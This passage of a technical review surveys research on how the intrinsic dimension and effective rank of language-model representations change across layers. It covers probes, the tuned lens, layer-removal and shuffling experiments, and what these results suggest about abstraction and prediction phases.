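Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, tested 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 1,420 prompts each, using questions from 12 benchmarks in which the model selects an answer. In all 14, the effective rank of the prompt's tokens fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was only about 11% of the way through, around the fourth of 28 layers, so it is not always near the middle.

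Eliasof reads this as two stages, in which the model compresses the whole prompt into a shared representation and then compares the possible answers. When Eliasof read out the preferred answer at intermediate layers, accuracy was highest well after the minimum, about 74% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. But the minimum barely moved when Eliasof reworded the prompt, reordered the answers or replaced them with placeholders of similar length, as one would expect if the valley came mostly from the first token.

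Another of Eliasof's experiments shows that the model can keep details about individual answers even where the effective rank is low. Eliasof replaced one answer in a prompt with another of the same token length, then copied only the new answer's vectors from the most compressed region into a run of the original prompt. This made the new answer the model's top choice in about one in ten examples.

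Researchers disagree about how useful the compressed layers are. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by at least 2% on average on a text-embedding benchmark. Skean and colleagues argue that the strongest representations are in the low-entropy region. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same dip in entropy, but in its tests, representations separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. Near the minimum, shared words still strongly influenced the representations. The best layer can therefore be an intermediate layer without being the most compressed.

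### How one model can have both

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-2.8B's representations, measured across 10,000 passages, rises to a peak and then falls from layer to layer. Eliasof found that their effective rank, measured within individual prompts, dips and then recovers. These results are compatible because they describe different sets of representations.

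The first token's very large vector could explain both results at the same layer. It dominates the set of token vectors from one prompt, but it is absent from a set of last-token vectors from different prompts, which can still vary along dozens of independent directions.

Even when a point cloud is drawn from many texts, its dimensionality on a linear measure can fall and then rise again across layers, because a few huge vectors can account for most of the variance. Those vectors change only a few of the distance ratios that GRIDE uses.

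Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found such valleys. They collected the vectors of individual words from many sentences and counted the PCA directions needed to explain between 50 and 95% of the variance. In Pythia-6.9B, a handful of directions in the middle layers explained even 95%, and the count rose again only in the last few layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension in the same size of model.

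Li and Subramani found that collapses of this kind coincide with a few coordinates of unusually large magnitude. If such a coordinate varied widely among last-token vectors, it would act like the long side of the stretched strip, and GRIDE would give a dimension close to 1. Since GRIDE gives a peak instead, the large values probably affect only a few tokens, or hardly vary among the last tokens of different passages. Words at the start of a sentence are one possible source, because if a model adds no special marker before the text, the first word supplies the first token, where massive activations tend to occur.

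| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Result in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Doimo and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 passages | Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | Peak, later in OPT |
| Li and Subramani | Words from many sentences | Number of PCA directions | Collapse in some families, gradual decline in others |
| Skean and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy | Valley |
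| Eliasof | Tokens of one prompt | Effective rank | Valley, very early in Qwen2.5-7B |

The opposite shapes therefore do not contradict each other, but their interpretations are harder to reconcile. If the first token causes most of the valley, the valley is weak evidence that the middle layers filter out details of the text, and it does not count against an abstraction phase in those layers. If the ordinary tokens also become more alike, some of the compression is real. Measuring the valley with and without the first token would distinguish these possibilities.

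### Differences between model families

Li and Subramani compared 25 models. The number of PCA directions declined gradually with depth in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, as it did in the older bidirectional models BERT and DeBERTa. It collapsed in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Neither group had the mid-depth peak seen with GRIDE.

Model age does not explain the split, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The size of the largest values fits better. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B they reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A few coordinates can thus make the linear profiles of two models differ greatly, without any comparable difference in how the models process language.

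Architecture may matter too. *Does Representation Matter?* also compares Pythia with Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Pythia's measures changed markedly in the intermediate layers, while Mamba's stayed more stable. This fits the link Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues draw between valleys and attention sinks, although the two architectures differ in many other ways.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used a different measure, the effective number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They then took the exponential of the entropy of the features' relative contributions. In Pythia-70M, this number peaked in the early feed-forward networks and then declined, a pattern they compared to the profile that Ansuini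 and colleagues found in image networks. Pythia-160M also peaked early, with its intrinsic dimension highest at the third of its 12 layers.

The evidence for the valley covers a wider range of models than the evidence for the peak. Researchers have measured valleys in models with up to 120 billion parameters, while the GRIDE profiles described here only go up to 13 billion. Both measurements require a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can make them only on models with public weights.

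### Transformers with a narrower middle

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving layers different widths improves a model. At 500 million parameters, they compared models that were widest in the middle, narrowest in the middle, steadily widening or steadily narrowing. The models with a narrow middle had the lowest prediction loss (average surprisal on the training text), even though a peak in dimensionality in the middle layers might suggest that those layers need more width. The researchers had originally planned to widen the middle because other research associates those layers with meaning.

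In Wu and colleagues' final design, the width shrinks to 30% of the standard model's about three-quarters of the way through, then grows again. The coordinates left out of a narrow layer skip it and return when the layers widen. With 2 billion parameters, this model reached a loss of 2.726, compared with 2.751 for a constant-width model of the same size. Wu and colleagues estimate, from curves fitted across model sizes, that the design could match the constant-width model's loss with 22% less computation.

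This is compatible with a peak in intrinsic dimension. The narrowest layer of the 2-billion-parameter model has about 480 coordinates, far more than the tens of dimensions estimated with GRIDE. That layer also comes later than the main peak in most of the models that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured. High intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to how wide a layer should be, because the layers of a standard model have far more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension of their representations.

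In the constant-width model, matrix entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, forming a deep valley. The variable-width model avoided this collapse and still predicted text better, so a deep valley is not necessary for good prediction. The valley may not be harmful either, because the variable-width design also changed how many parameters each layer had and which coordinates it could modify, and these changes could also explain the better prediction.

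### What the profiles leave open

A rise in intrinsic dimension over the early layers does not by itself show that a model is building abstract features. Before the first layer, 20-token passages that end in the same token all have the same last-token vector. Attention then mixes in the preceding words, which spreads the vectors apart and would raise the dimension somewhat even if the model did nothing more sophisticated. The scaling effect from the stretched strip could add to the rise if early layers reduce the influence of one dominant feature, such as the identity of the final token.

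Comparisons between trained models also leave the peak's function unclear. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues tested whether models with higher or earlier peaks predict text better, using one data point for each combination of model and text collection. Surprisal tended to be lower where the peak was higher (rank correlation −0.46), but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.09$). The correlation with the peak's starting point was stronger, with lower surprisal where the peak began earlier (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.01$).

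They suggest that an early peak leaves more layers for refining the prediction. But the 15 data points come from only five models, with three points each, and points from the same model are not independent evidence. OPT has by far the latest peak. If it also predicts these texts less well, for instance because of its training data, its three points alone could account for much of the correlation.

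## Controlled changes of text and training: what produces the peak

Comparing trained models cannot show what causes the peak in intrinsic dimension, because the models differ in too many ways. Researchers can learn more by giving one model different versions of a text, or by giving the same text to one model at different stages of its training.

### Shuffling the words

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled all the tokens within each text collection, cut the result into 20-token passages and ran these through their five trained models. Intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer, and the high peak disappeared.

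Each model had the same architecture and weights as before, so the middle layers' position in the stack is not enough to produce a high peak. Word frequency can't explain the peak either, because shuffling doesn't change how often each word occurs. Attention also mixes earlier words into the last token's vector in shuffled passages, so this mixing alone isn't enough.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size $k$ separately for normal and shuffled text, and the two values differed in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and text collection. This difference probably had little effect on the comparison, because halving or doubling $k$ barely changed their estimates for normal text.

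A bigger problem is that shuffling words across a whole collection removes topic as well as grammar, since a passage about football becomes 20 words from 20 different places. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, shuffled words only within each sentence, so each sentence kept its own words. Intrinsic dimension still fell in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so losing word order is enough to lower it.

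Shuffled text is also unlike the training data, and the models may simply handle unfamiliar input badly. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that a model cannot combine the words of a shuffled sentence into a meaning. Their unshuffled sentences were unusual too, because they filled a template with random words, but those sentences were grammatical.

Shuffling the words barely changed intrinsic dimension for five-word sentences such as "The teacher feeds the dog", but lowered it more as sentences got longer, up to 17 words. This suggests that an unfamiliar word order is not enough to lower intrinsic dimension, although short sentences also have less variation to lose.

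Shuffling has the opposite effect within a single prompt. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured intrinsic dimension across the 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 prompts from the Pile. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling made the peak higher. The paper cites earlier evidence that representations with shared meaning have a lower intrinsic dimension. The tokens of a coherent prompt share a subject, and shuffling weakens that link, whereas the last tokens of 10,000 unrelated passages share no subject to begin with. The finding that shuffling removes the peak therefore applies only to last tokens taken from separate passages.

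The single-prompt result also helps to explain the compression valley. GRIDE gives a peak for the same kind of cloud in which linear measures usually show a dip. A few very long vectors have little effect on GRIDE, so this difference supports the view that they cause much of the valley.

### Form and meaning

Lee and colleagues also varied how freely words could combine. Their longest template produces 17-word sentences with, by their count, 12 variable slots, each with its own list of 50 words. They filled every slot independently in one version and tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four in the others. With groups of three, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" could occur, but "strong French doctor" could not. Tying the slots cut the number of independent choices per sentence from 12 to 6, 4 or 3 without changing how common each word was.

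More independent choices gave a higher intrinsic dimension in every trained model. In coherent sentences, going from 3 to 12 choices raised it by about 25, so intrinsic dimension does not simply count the choices. The increase may exceed the 9 added choices because the 50 words for a slot differ from each other in several ways.

The linear effective dimension, measured as the number of directions that explain 99% of the variance, also rose with the number of choices. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, intrinsic dimension fell but linear dimension rose. Linear dimension also depended more on model size. For coherent sentences with 12 choices, each additional 1,000 numbers in a Pythia model's vectors added about 460 linear directions but only about two intrinsic dimensions, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero.

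Lee and colleagues explain the effect of shuffling with an argument from Recanatesi and colleagues about networks that learn to predict. Such a network has to keep many possible inputs and outputs apart, which spreads its vectors over more straight directions. It also has to find the few underlying variables that help it predict, which keeps the vectors near a surface of low intrinsic dimension. On this account, shuffling raises linear dimension, which reflects form, because shuffled sentences are more varied in form. It lowers intrinsic dimension, which reflects meaning, because they have no sentence-level meaning for the model to extract.

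As a test, the researchers compressed each dataset with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and used the compressed file size as a measure of surface variety. Across the eight datasets (coherent and shuffled versions for each of the four degrees of freedom), the rank correlation between file size and linear dimension was at least 0.86 in seven of nine models. The correlation with intrinsic dimension was between −0.36 and 0.05. The clearest exception was Pythia-160M, where the correlation with linear dimension was −0.50. In its middle layers, a few coordinates had such large values that fewer than 50 directions explained 99% of the variance in its representations of shuffled text.

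The weak correlation between file size and intrinsic dimension adds little evidence, because it follows from results that Lee and colleagues already had. File size increases both when words combine more freely and when they are out of order. Intrinsic dimension rises with the first change and falls with the second, so the two effects partly cancel, leaving a correlation near zero.

A simpler possible explanation is that the last word largely determines the last token's vector. Every coherent 17-word sentence ends in one of 50 job nouns, but a shuffled one can end in any of its words, which makes hundreds of possible endings. The shuffled sentences would then form hundreds of clusters, whose centres could spread over hundreds of directions while the points inside each cluster differed in only a few ways. Linear dimension would be high and intrinsic dimension low because the model had combined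 the last word with the earlier ones only weakly.

Researchers can remove the effect of the last word by giving every text the same ending. Haim and McNamee (2026) did this in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, using 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles for each text length. Every sequence ended in a full stop, which they removed before shuffling and then put back. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the participation ratio tended to be higher for ordered text than for shuffled text, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found with their linear measure. The same was true for the fourth token from the end, which varied between texts, so the identical endings do not explain the reversal.

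The choice of linear measure might explain why the two studies' results differ. The participation ratio depends mostly on the directions with the largest variances, whereas the 99% count also includes many small ones. Shuffling could concentrate variance in a few large directions and still increase the number of small ones. Lee and colleagues also computed participation ratios, but did not interpret them because they were below the intrinsic dimension. The two studies also used different texts, and nobody has yet compared all three measures on the same sentences with the ending held fixed. The claim that linear dimension reflects form is therefore safest when limited to the 99% count on template sentences.

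### Following the profile through training

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in Pythia-6.9B at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model that EleutherAI saved during training and released. They found that the profile across layers became higher and more sharply peaked as training went on. The architecture and the test passages stayed the same, so the change must come from what the model learned.

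They describe the peak as absent in untrained models, although the earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000, about 0.4% of the way through training. Haim and McNamee measured the participation ratio in fully untrained models and also found a profile qualitatively different from that of trained ones. An untrained transformer has the same layers, residual stream and attention mechanism as a trained one, so these alone do not produce the trained profile.

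Lee and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension dropped sharply before about step 1,000 of training in Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After that, it became much higher in some layers than in others. This is compatible with the growth that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues saw, because step 512 may already have been close to the low point. An untrained model's representations can therefore have a fairly high intrinsic dimension without the peak across layers.

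At around step 1,000, the models' scores also began to climb on benchmarks such as LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. Earlier in training, intrinsic dimension depended on how freely words combined, even in shuffled sentences. From about step 1,000, this dependence nearly disappeared in shuffled sentences but remained strong in coherent ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that this is when the models learned to extract meaning.

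The match in timing is weak evidence about cause. Linear dimension also changed abruptly at around step 1,000, and both measures did so on shuffled text too, so at least part of the change does not depend on understanding sentences. The checkpoints show that the peak is learned, but many abilities improve at once during training, so we cannot tell from the checkpoints alone whether learning grammar produces it.

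### Sentences that differ in one respect

Shuffling a sentence is a crude change because the result is hardly language. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of grammatical English sentences. It tests six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B) and applies TwoNN to the last token's vector. In a first reference run on 100-word sequences from Wikipedia, all six models had a peak in the middle layers, which extends the finding to the Gemma and Qwen families.

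They then compared an easier and a harder version of each sentence in three ways:

- **Coordination and subordination.** "Quinn is rejoicing and Mary is screaming" puts two clauses side by side. Replacing "and" with "that" places the second clause inside the first. The main experiment used four clauses, so the two versions differed in three short words.
- **Right-branching and centre-embedding.** "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" is easier to read than "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", where a clause separates the subject from its verb.
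- **Unambiguous and ambiguous attachment.** In "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold", only the mother can have given birth. If "friend" replaces "boy", it could be either person.

The first two comparisons used 50,000 sentence pairs each, and the third used 10,880. In all three, the models assigned higher average surprisal to the harder sentences, consistent with psycholinguistic findings on reading difficulty. The table shows surprisal differences in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

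| Harder version | Extra surprisal per token, across six models | Where its intrinsic dimension is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | 0.24 to 0.76 nats | From around the Wikipedia peak onwards |
| Centre-embedding | 0.14 to 0.40 nats | Before the Wikipedia peak |
| Ambiguous attachment | 0.02 to 0.11 nats | Most layers, by a small margin |

Subordination gives the clearest result. The curves for the two versions overlap in the early layers and separate within the peak or just before it, after which intrinsic dimension stays higher for subordination. They separate considerably earlier only in Qwen. Both versions end in the same word, so the final word cannot cause the difference. The word "that" is also unlikely to cause it by itself, because the difference is small or absent in two-clause sentences and usually weaker with three clauses than with four. Intrinsic dimension is also lower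 when clauses are joined by "or" than by "that".

Centre-embedded sentences have a higher intrinsic dimension than right-branching ones in the layers before the peak, or until slightly after it in Pythia. The curves then merge, and in four of the six models right-branching sentences end up higher. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the early difference comes from matching the subject to its distant verb, and that the later reversal occurs because right-branching sentences end inside a nested clause.

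To check this, they tested sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which have a nested clause in the middle but none at the end. As their explanation predicts, intrinsic dimension did not stay high after the peak. But these sentences end in a noun, while the others end in a verb form such as "waiting", so the type of final word could also have affected the result.

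Ambiguity has the weakest effect and no clear relation to the peak. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model may represent both readings until the end of the sentence. These pairs also differ in their nouns, so some of the effect could come from vocabulary. The surprisal difference is also very small. In Pythia it is 0.02 nats, no larger than the standard error of either average.

Surprisal cannot explain all three patterns. Centre-embedded sentences are harder for the models to predict than right-branching ones, yet in most of the models they have lower intrinsic dimension in the layers after the peak. The peak therefore reflects more than how hard the text is to predict.

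### Checking the layers by similarity and removal

Baroni and colleagues also asked how similar a model's representations of the two versions were. They used *information imbalance*, which tests whether sentences that are close together in one set of representations are also close together in another. For each of $N$ sentences, one finds its nearest neighbour in set $A$ and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in set $B$. If $r_i$ is this rank for sentence $i$, then

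$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The result is close to 0 if neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and about 1 if closeness in $A$ does not predict closeness in $B$. With 10,000 sentences, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. As a check, Baroni and colleagues compared active sentences with their passive versions and got values near 0. When they paired each active sentence with an unrelated passive one, they got values near 1.

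For coordination and subordination, the imbalance was generally below 0.1, as expected for sentences with nearly the same words. Within the peak, however, neighbours among the subordinated sentences began to predict neighbours among the coordinated ones better than the reverse in five of the six models. This makes sense if the model represents who is rejoicing and who is screaming in both versions, but also represents what Quinn is rejoicing about in the subordinated one. Centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, which mean nearly the same thing, showed no such asymmetry. The ambiguous sentences had no natural partners for this comparison because their nouns differed.

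For a more causal test, they removed one layer at a time, passing the residual stream straight from the layer before it to the layer after it, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change more predictions for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Mistral, the share of unchanged predictions dropped especially for subordinated sentences when the removed layer was within the peak, although the paper's appendix attributes Mistral's drop to the coordinated sentences. In Qwen the drop came just after the peak, and in Gemma it was larger for coordinated sentences. For the other two contrasts, removing a layer affected both versions about equally.

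In most of the models, the layers at the peak matter more than their neighbours for processing deeply nested sentences. But removing a layer removes all of its computation, not just the dimensions it adds. The experiment therefore shows that processing these sentences depends on something these layers do, but it cannot show that processing them requires a high intrinsic dimension.

### The peak and the quality of prediction

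If the peak reflects useful processing, better models might have higher or earlier peaks. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found correlations between the peak and surprisal that suggest this, but the correlations are based on only five models. With five independent points, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

The relation between dimension and prediction also depends on what researchers compare. Viswanathan and colleagues found that, within one model, prompts with higher average surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension across their tokens. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that, among several Llama models, those that performed better on its tasks had a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer, and calls the measure a weak proxy for a model's ability to generalize. Neither result contradicts a link between good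 models and high mid-depth peaks, because the first compares prompts and the second concerns the last layer. But they mean that a high intrinsic dimension alone is not a sign of a good model.

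## What the layers before and after the peak contain and do

Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways a layer's vectors vary, but not what that variation represents. Testing the two-phase account therefore requires finding out what information each layer's vectors contain and what each layer contributes to the prediction.

If the account is right, surface details, such as a sentence's length and exact words, should become harder to recover on the way to the peak. Grammar and meaning should become easier to recover, and should be easiest to recover by the end of the peak. Information about the next token should increase mainly after the peak.

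### Probes for surface details, grammar and meaning

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues trained probes on the last-token vectors of their five models, using tasks that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018. Each probe was a small neural network trained on the vectors of only one layer.

| Task | What the probe has to work out | Accuracy from layer to layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | How many tokens the sentence has | Falls sharply from the start of the peak or just before |
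| Word Content | Whether a particular word occurs | Falls after the first few layers, tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | Rises and levels off within the peak |
| Odd Man Out | Whether one word makes no sense in the sentence | Rises and levels off within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two clauses are in an implausible order | Rises and levels off within the peak |

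After levelling off, accuracy on the last three tasks mostly stayed the same up to the output. In OLMo, though, it sometimes peaked late, around the model's second rise in intrinsic dimension. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues think accuracy on Word Content recovers because the model is about to produce a specific word, which again requires concrete information about words.

They also trained linear classifiers to predict whether film reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic. Accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the peak and stayed high afterwards. They did not fine-tune the layers, because that might have changed the intrinsic dimension they wanted to compare with accuracy.

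In four of the five models, the peak covers over 40% of the layers, so accuracy could level off at many different depths and still fall within it. OPT is a better test because its peak is narrower and later. Its accuracy also levelled off later than in the other models, as the two-phase account predicts.

The Sentence Length task is less informative about OPT. OPT adds a vector for each word position to the token embeddings, so the last token's vector directly encodes the sentence's length from the start. This may be why accuracy held fairly steady until the peak began.

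Bigram Shift and Odd Man Out may also be easier than they seem. An out-of-place word has high surprisal, and a trace of this in the last token's vector could be enough for the probe to succeed. A model must be sensitive to grammar and plausibility to produce that trace, but it doesn't have to represent the sentence's full meaning.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used linear probes on the same collection of tasks for their six OPT and Pythia models. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in a vector, so it finds only what the layer already represents along a straight direction, whereas a small neural network can compute part of the answer itself. Accuracy on meaning was again highest around the peak. Accuracy on surface features fell with depth, but with no clear relation to the peak. The peak therefore matches the appearance of information about grammar and meaning better than the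 loss of surface detail.

The same researchers probed three speech models, two versions of WavLM and the encoder of Whisper. Acoustic features were easiest to recover from the early layers, and meaning from late layers with a high intrinsic dimension. WavLM learns by filling in masked stretches of speech, while Whisper's encoder processes audio for a separate network that produces the transcript. The link between high dimension and meaning therefore also appears in models that don't predict text from left to right.

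None of these results shows that the model uses the information a probe can recover. This limitation matters most for the flat stretch after the peak. Because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, a probe could still recover a sentence's sentiment from the last ten layers even if none of those layers used it.

### Comparing layers by their neighbours

Unlike a probe, information imbalance doesn't require researchers to choose a property to test for. Baroni and colleagues used this measure to compare pairs of sentences. It is low when neighbours in one set of vectors are also neighbours in the other. Because it uses only the ranking of distances, it can compare layers with very different dimensions.

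Cheng, Doimo and colleagues computed the information imbalance from every layer to the first and found that it was highest around the peak in intrinsic dimension. Passages with similar vectors at the peak therefore tended to have dissimilar vectors in the first layer. The researchers conclude that the peak layers have lost the information in the initial representation and instead capture something more abstract.

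That conclusion is a little too strong. At the first layer, a passage's last-token vector mainly reflects the last token, so passages that end in the same word are probably close together. A high imbalance shows that the final word no longer determines which passages are neighbours, but a probe might still recover that word from the vector.

They also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer predicted well, meaning with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This count dipped at the peak. The peak layers resemble each other, but an input's neighbours in these layers soon stop matching its neighbours in later layers, as one would expect if the model starts doing something different.

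High dimension alone could produce part of this dip, although comparisons between models provide evidence against this. In a high-dimensional cloud, many points are almost equally far from any given point, so a small change to the vectors can change which is nearest. If neighbours at the peak were that fragile, they would be unlikely to match across models. But when Cheng, Doimo and colleagues compared pairs of models, the layers at one model's peak predicted neighbours at the other's peak well.

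Pythia and OPT, which had the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted neighbours in the other models better than those models predicted neighbours in Pythia and OPT. Pythia and OPT also predicted each other's neighbours well. This suggests that their extra dimensions represent real properties of the text beyond those the other models represent. Some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so agreement is not unique to the peak.

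The comparison with the last layer gives less support to the two-phase account. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found no clear relation between the peak and the imbalance towards the last layer, and left the question to later work. If the model switched to prediction at the peak, we might expect the imbalance to change there.

### When information about the next token appears

To see how far the prediction has developed by a given layer, researchers apply the model's unembedding to that layer's vector, as if it came from the last layer, and look at the resulting probabilities. This technique, the *logit lens*, can underestimate how far the prediction has developed in early layers, because they may represent the same information along different directions from the last layer.

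*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *tuned lens*, which corrects for this by fitting a separate map from each layer to the vocabulary. The remaining loss shows how much information about the next token is available in a form a linear map can use.

Cheng and Antonello applied the tuned lens to OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers. The next-token prediction loss turned sharply downwards at layer 17, the layer that also best predicts brain activity. They found a sharp change in the other sizes of OPT too, but a more gradual one in Pythia. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello later measured OPT-1.3B's highest intrinsic dimension at layer 15, so the loss starts to fall faster two layers after the peak.

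Surprisal also falls before the peak, so the earlier layers contribute to the prediction too. In OPT, only the rate of this fall changes near the peak. In Pythia, it is hard to tell at which layer the rate changes.

Cheng and Antonello used another method to look for a border, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same texts. In OPT-1.3B, the layers formed at least two blocks, with high similarity inside each block and lower similarity between them. Intrinsic dimension peaked roughly where the blocks met.

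Blocks are better evidence of a border than a steady decline in similarity would be, but they could have another cause. Linear CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance. If a few coordinates become very large at one layer and shrink again at a later one, the layers in between could form a block even if the rest of the vector changes gradually.

### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

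In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and either deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy.

Removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, leaving them spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Removing or swapping middle layers had little effect. Belrose and colleagues had already found that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other barely raised perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal.

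The output therefore can't depend on a switch from abstraction to prediction at any single middle layer. Swapping adjacent middle layers also did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that their exact order matters little. But these experiments don't rule out phases that are many layers long, because swapping layers 10 and 11 doesn't test whether layer 10 could replace layer 25.

This robustness is compatible with Baroni and colleagues' finding that peak layers matter more than their neighbours for nested sentences. Most tokens in ordinary text probably don't depend on deeply nested grammar, so an average over a large sample could easily hide a loss that affects only such sentences.

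Lad and colleagues propose four stages based on these interventions and on measurements of 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the first stage, *detokenization*, the model joins word pieces and nearby words into larger units. Attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, an attention component in an early layer moves information from the first pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.

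The model then builds features of the text's meaning, a stage the researchers call *feature engineering*. They tested this with pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", and trained linear probes to predict whether the word has the same meaning in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, was highest in the middle and then fell.

At the depth where the probes did best, the logit lens prediction was still spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model has represented the word's meaning by this point but not yet used it to predict the next token. The logit lens could account for part of the gap between the two measures, since predictions read with the tuned lens improve in early layers too. Still, a probe can clearly detect a feature well before that feature has much effect on the output.

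From about the middle of the stack, *prediction ensembling* turns these features into likely next tokens. Lad and colleagues found evidence for this by multiplying each feed-forward neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. *Prediction neurons*, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the depth.

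Prediction neurons appear to work in groups. In one test, Lad and colleagues used the neurons' activity to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups did better than single neurons, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. If many neurons contribute overlapping evidence, that would help explain why losing one layer does so little damage.

In the last layers, *suppression neurons*, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this stage *residual sharpening*, because the model seems to rule out unlikely tokens and discard features that are no longer useful. They also ran each layer in blocks of five neighbouring layers twice before going on to the next layer. Repeating layers in the second half of the stack made the final prediction more confident than in the unmodified model, and repeating earlier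 layers had a smaller effect.

The four stages fit reasonably well into two phases. Detokenization and feature engineering would belong to abstraction, and the last two stages to prediction. Both this study and the one by Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello include Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. In these models, intrinsic dimension peaks close to the midpoint, where prediction neurons generally begin to appear. Lad and colleagues did not test OPT, whose late peak would have made the comparison more demanding.

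### Where meaning appears

Valeriani and colleagues argue that the protein and image transformers they studied represent meaning in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. They averaged each input's token vectors, then measured how often its nearest neighbours had the same label, using 10 neighbours for protein families and 30 for image categories. In their account, the model first expands the data into many dimensions, then compresses it into a meaningful representation, and finally decodes that into the details of the output.

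Valeriani and colleagues found that, as a protein model with 650 million parameters trained, the early peak in dimensionality formed before the low-dimensional stretch in later layers. That stretch developed mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and they link this compression to the emergence of meaning.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be partly due to methods, since they used last-token vectors and trained classifiers. The choice of test could make a large difference. Suppose a layer's vectors vary equally along 40 independent directions, and one represents whether a film review is positive. A trained classifier can find that direction and ignore the other 39. A review's nearest neighbours depend on all 40, so they will often have the opposite sentiment. If a later layer removes most of the other directions, the neighbours will share the review's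 sentiment much more often, even though the later layer contains no more information about sentiment.

On this reading, both groups could be right about the same model. Meaning would become available at the peak along with many other features, but would dominate the distances between representations only after the model had dropped some of the others. But the data also differ. A protein family or image category is a single label, which can be preserved under heavy compression, whereas predicting what comes next in a sentence requires many of its details.

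*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* is harder to reconcile with a ceiling at the peak. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues gave language models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. For "The cat chased the dog", the paraphrase might be "It was the dog that the cat chased" and the distractor "The dog chased the cat". A layer passes if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor.

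In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the pass rate for averaged token vectors often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. The pass rate for last-token vectors stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and they still failed often on the harder of the two test sets.

This test also relies on distances, so the effect in the example with 40 directions could explain part of the result. But Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip when they trained linear classifiers on standard text-classification tasks. Accuracy improved from the early to the middle layers, fell at around 40 to 60% of the depth and then recovered. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. Performance in grouping similar texts generally improved with depth, while performance in reordering search results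 hardly changed.

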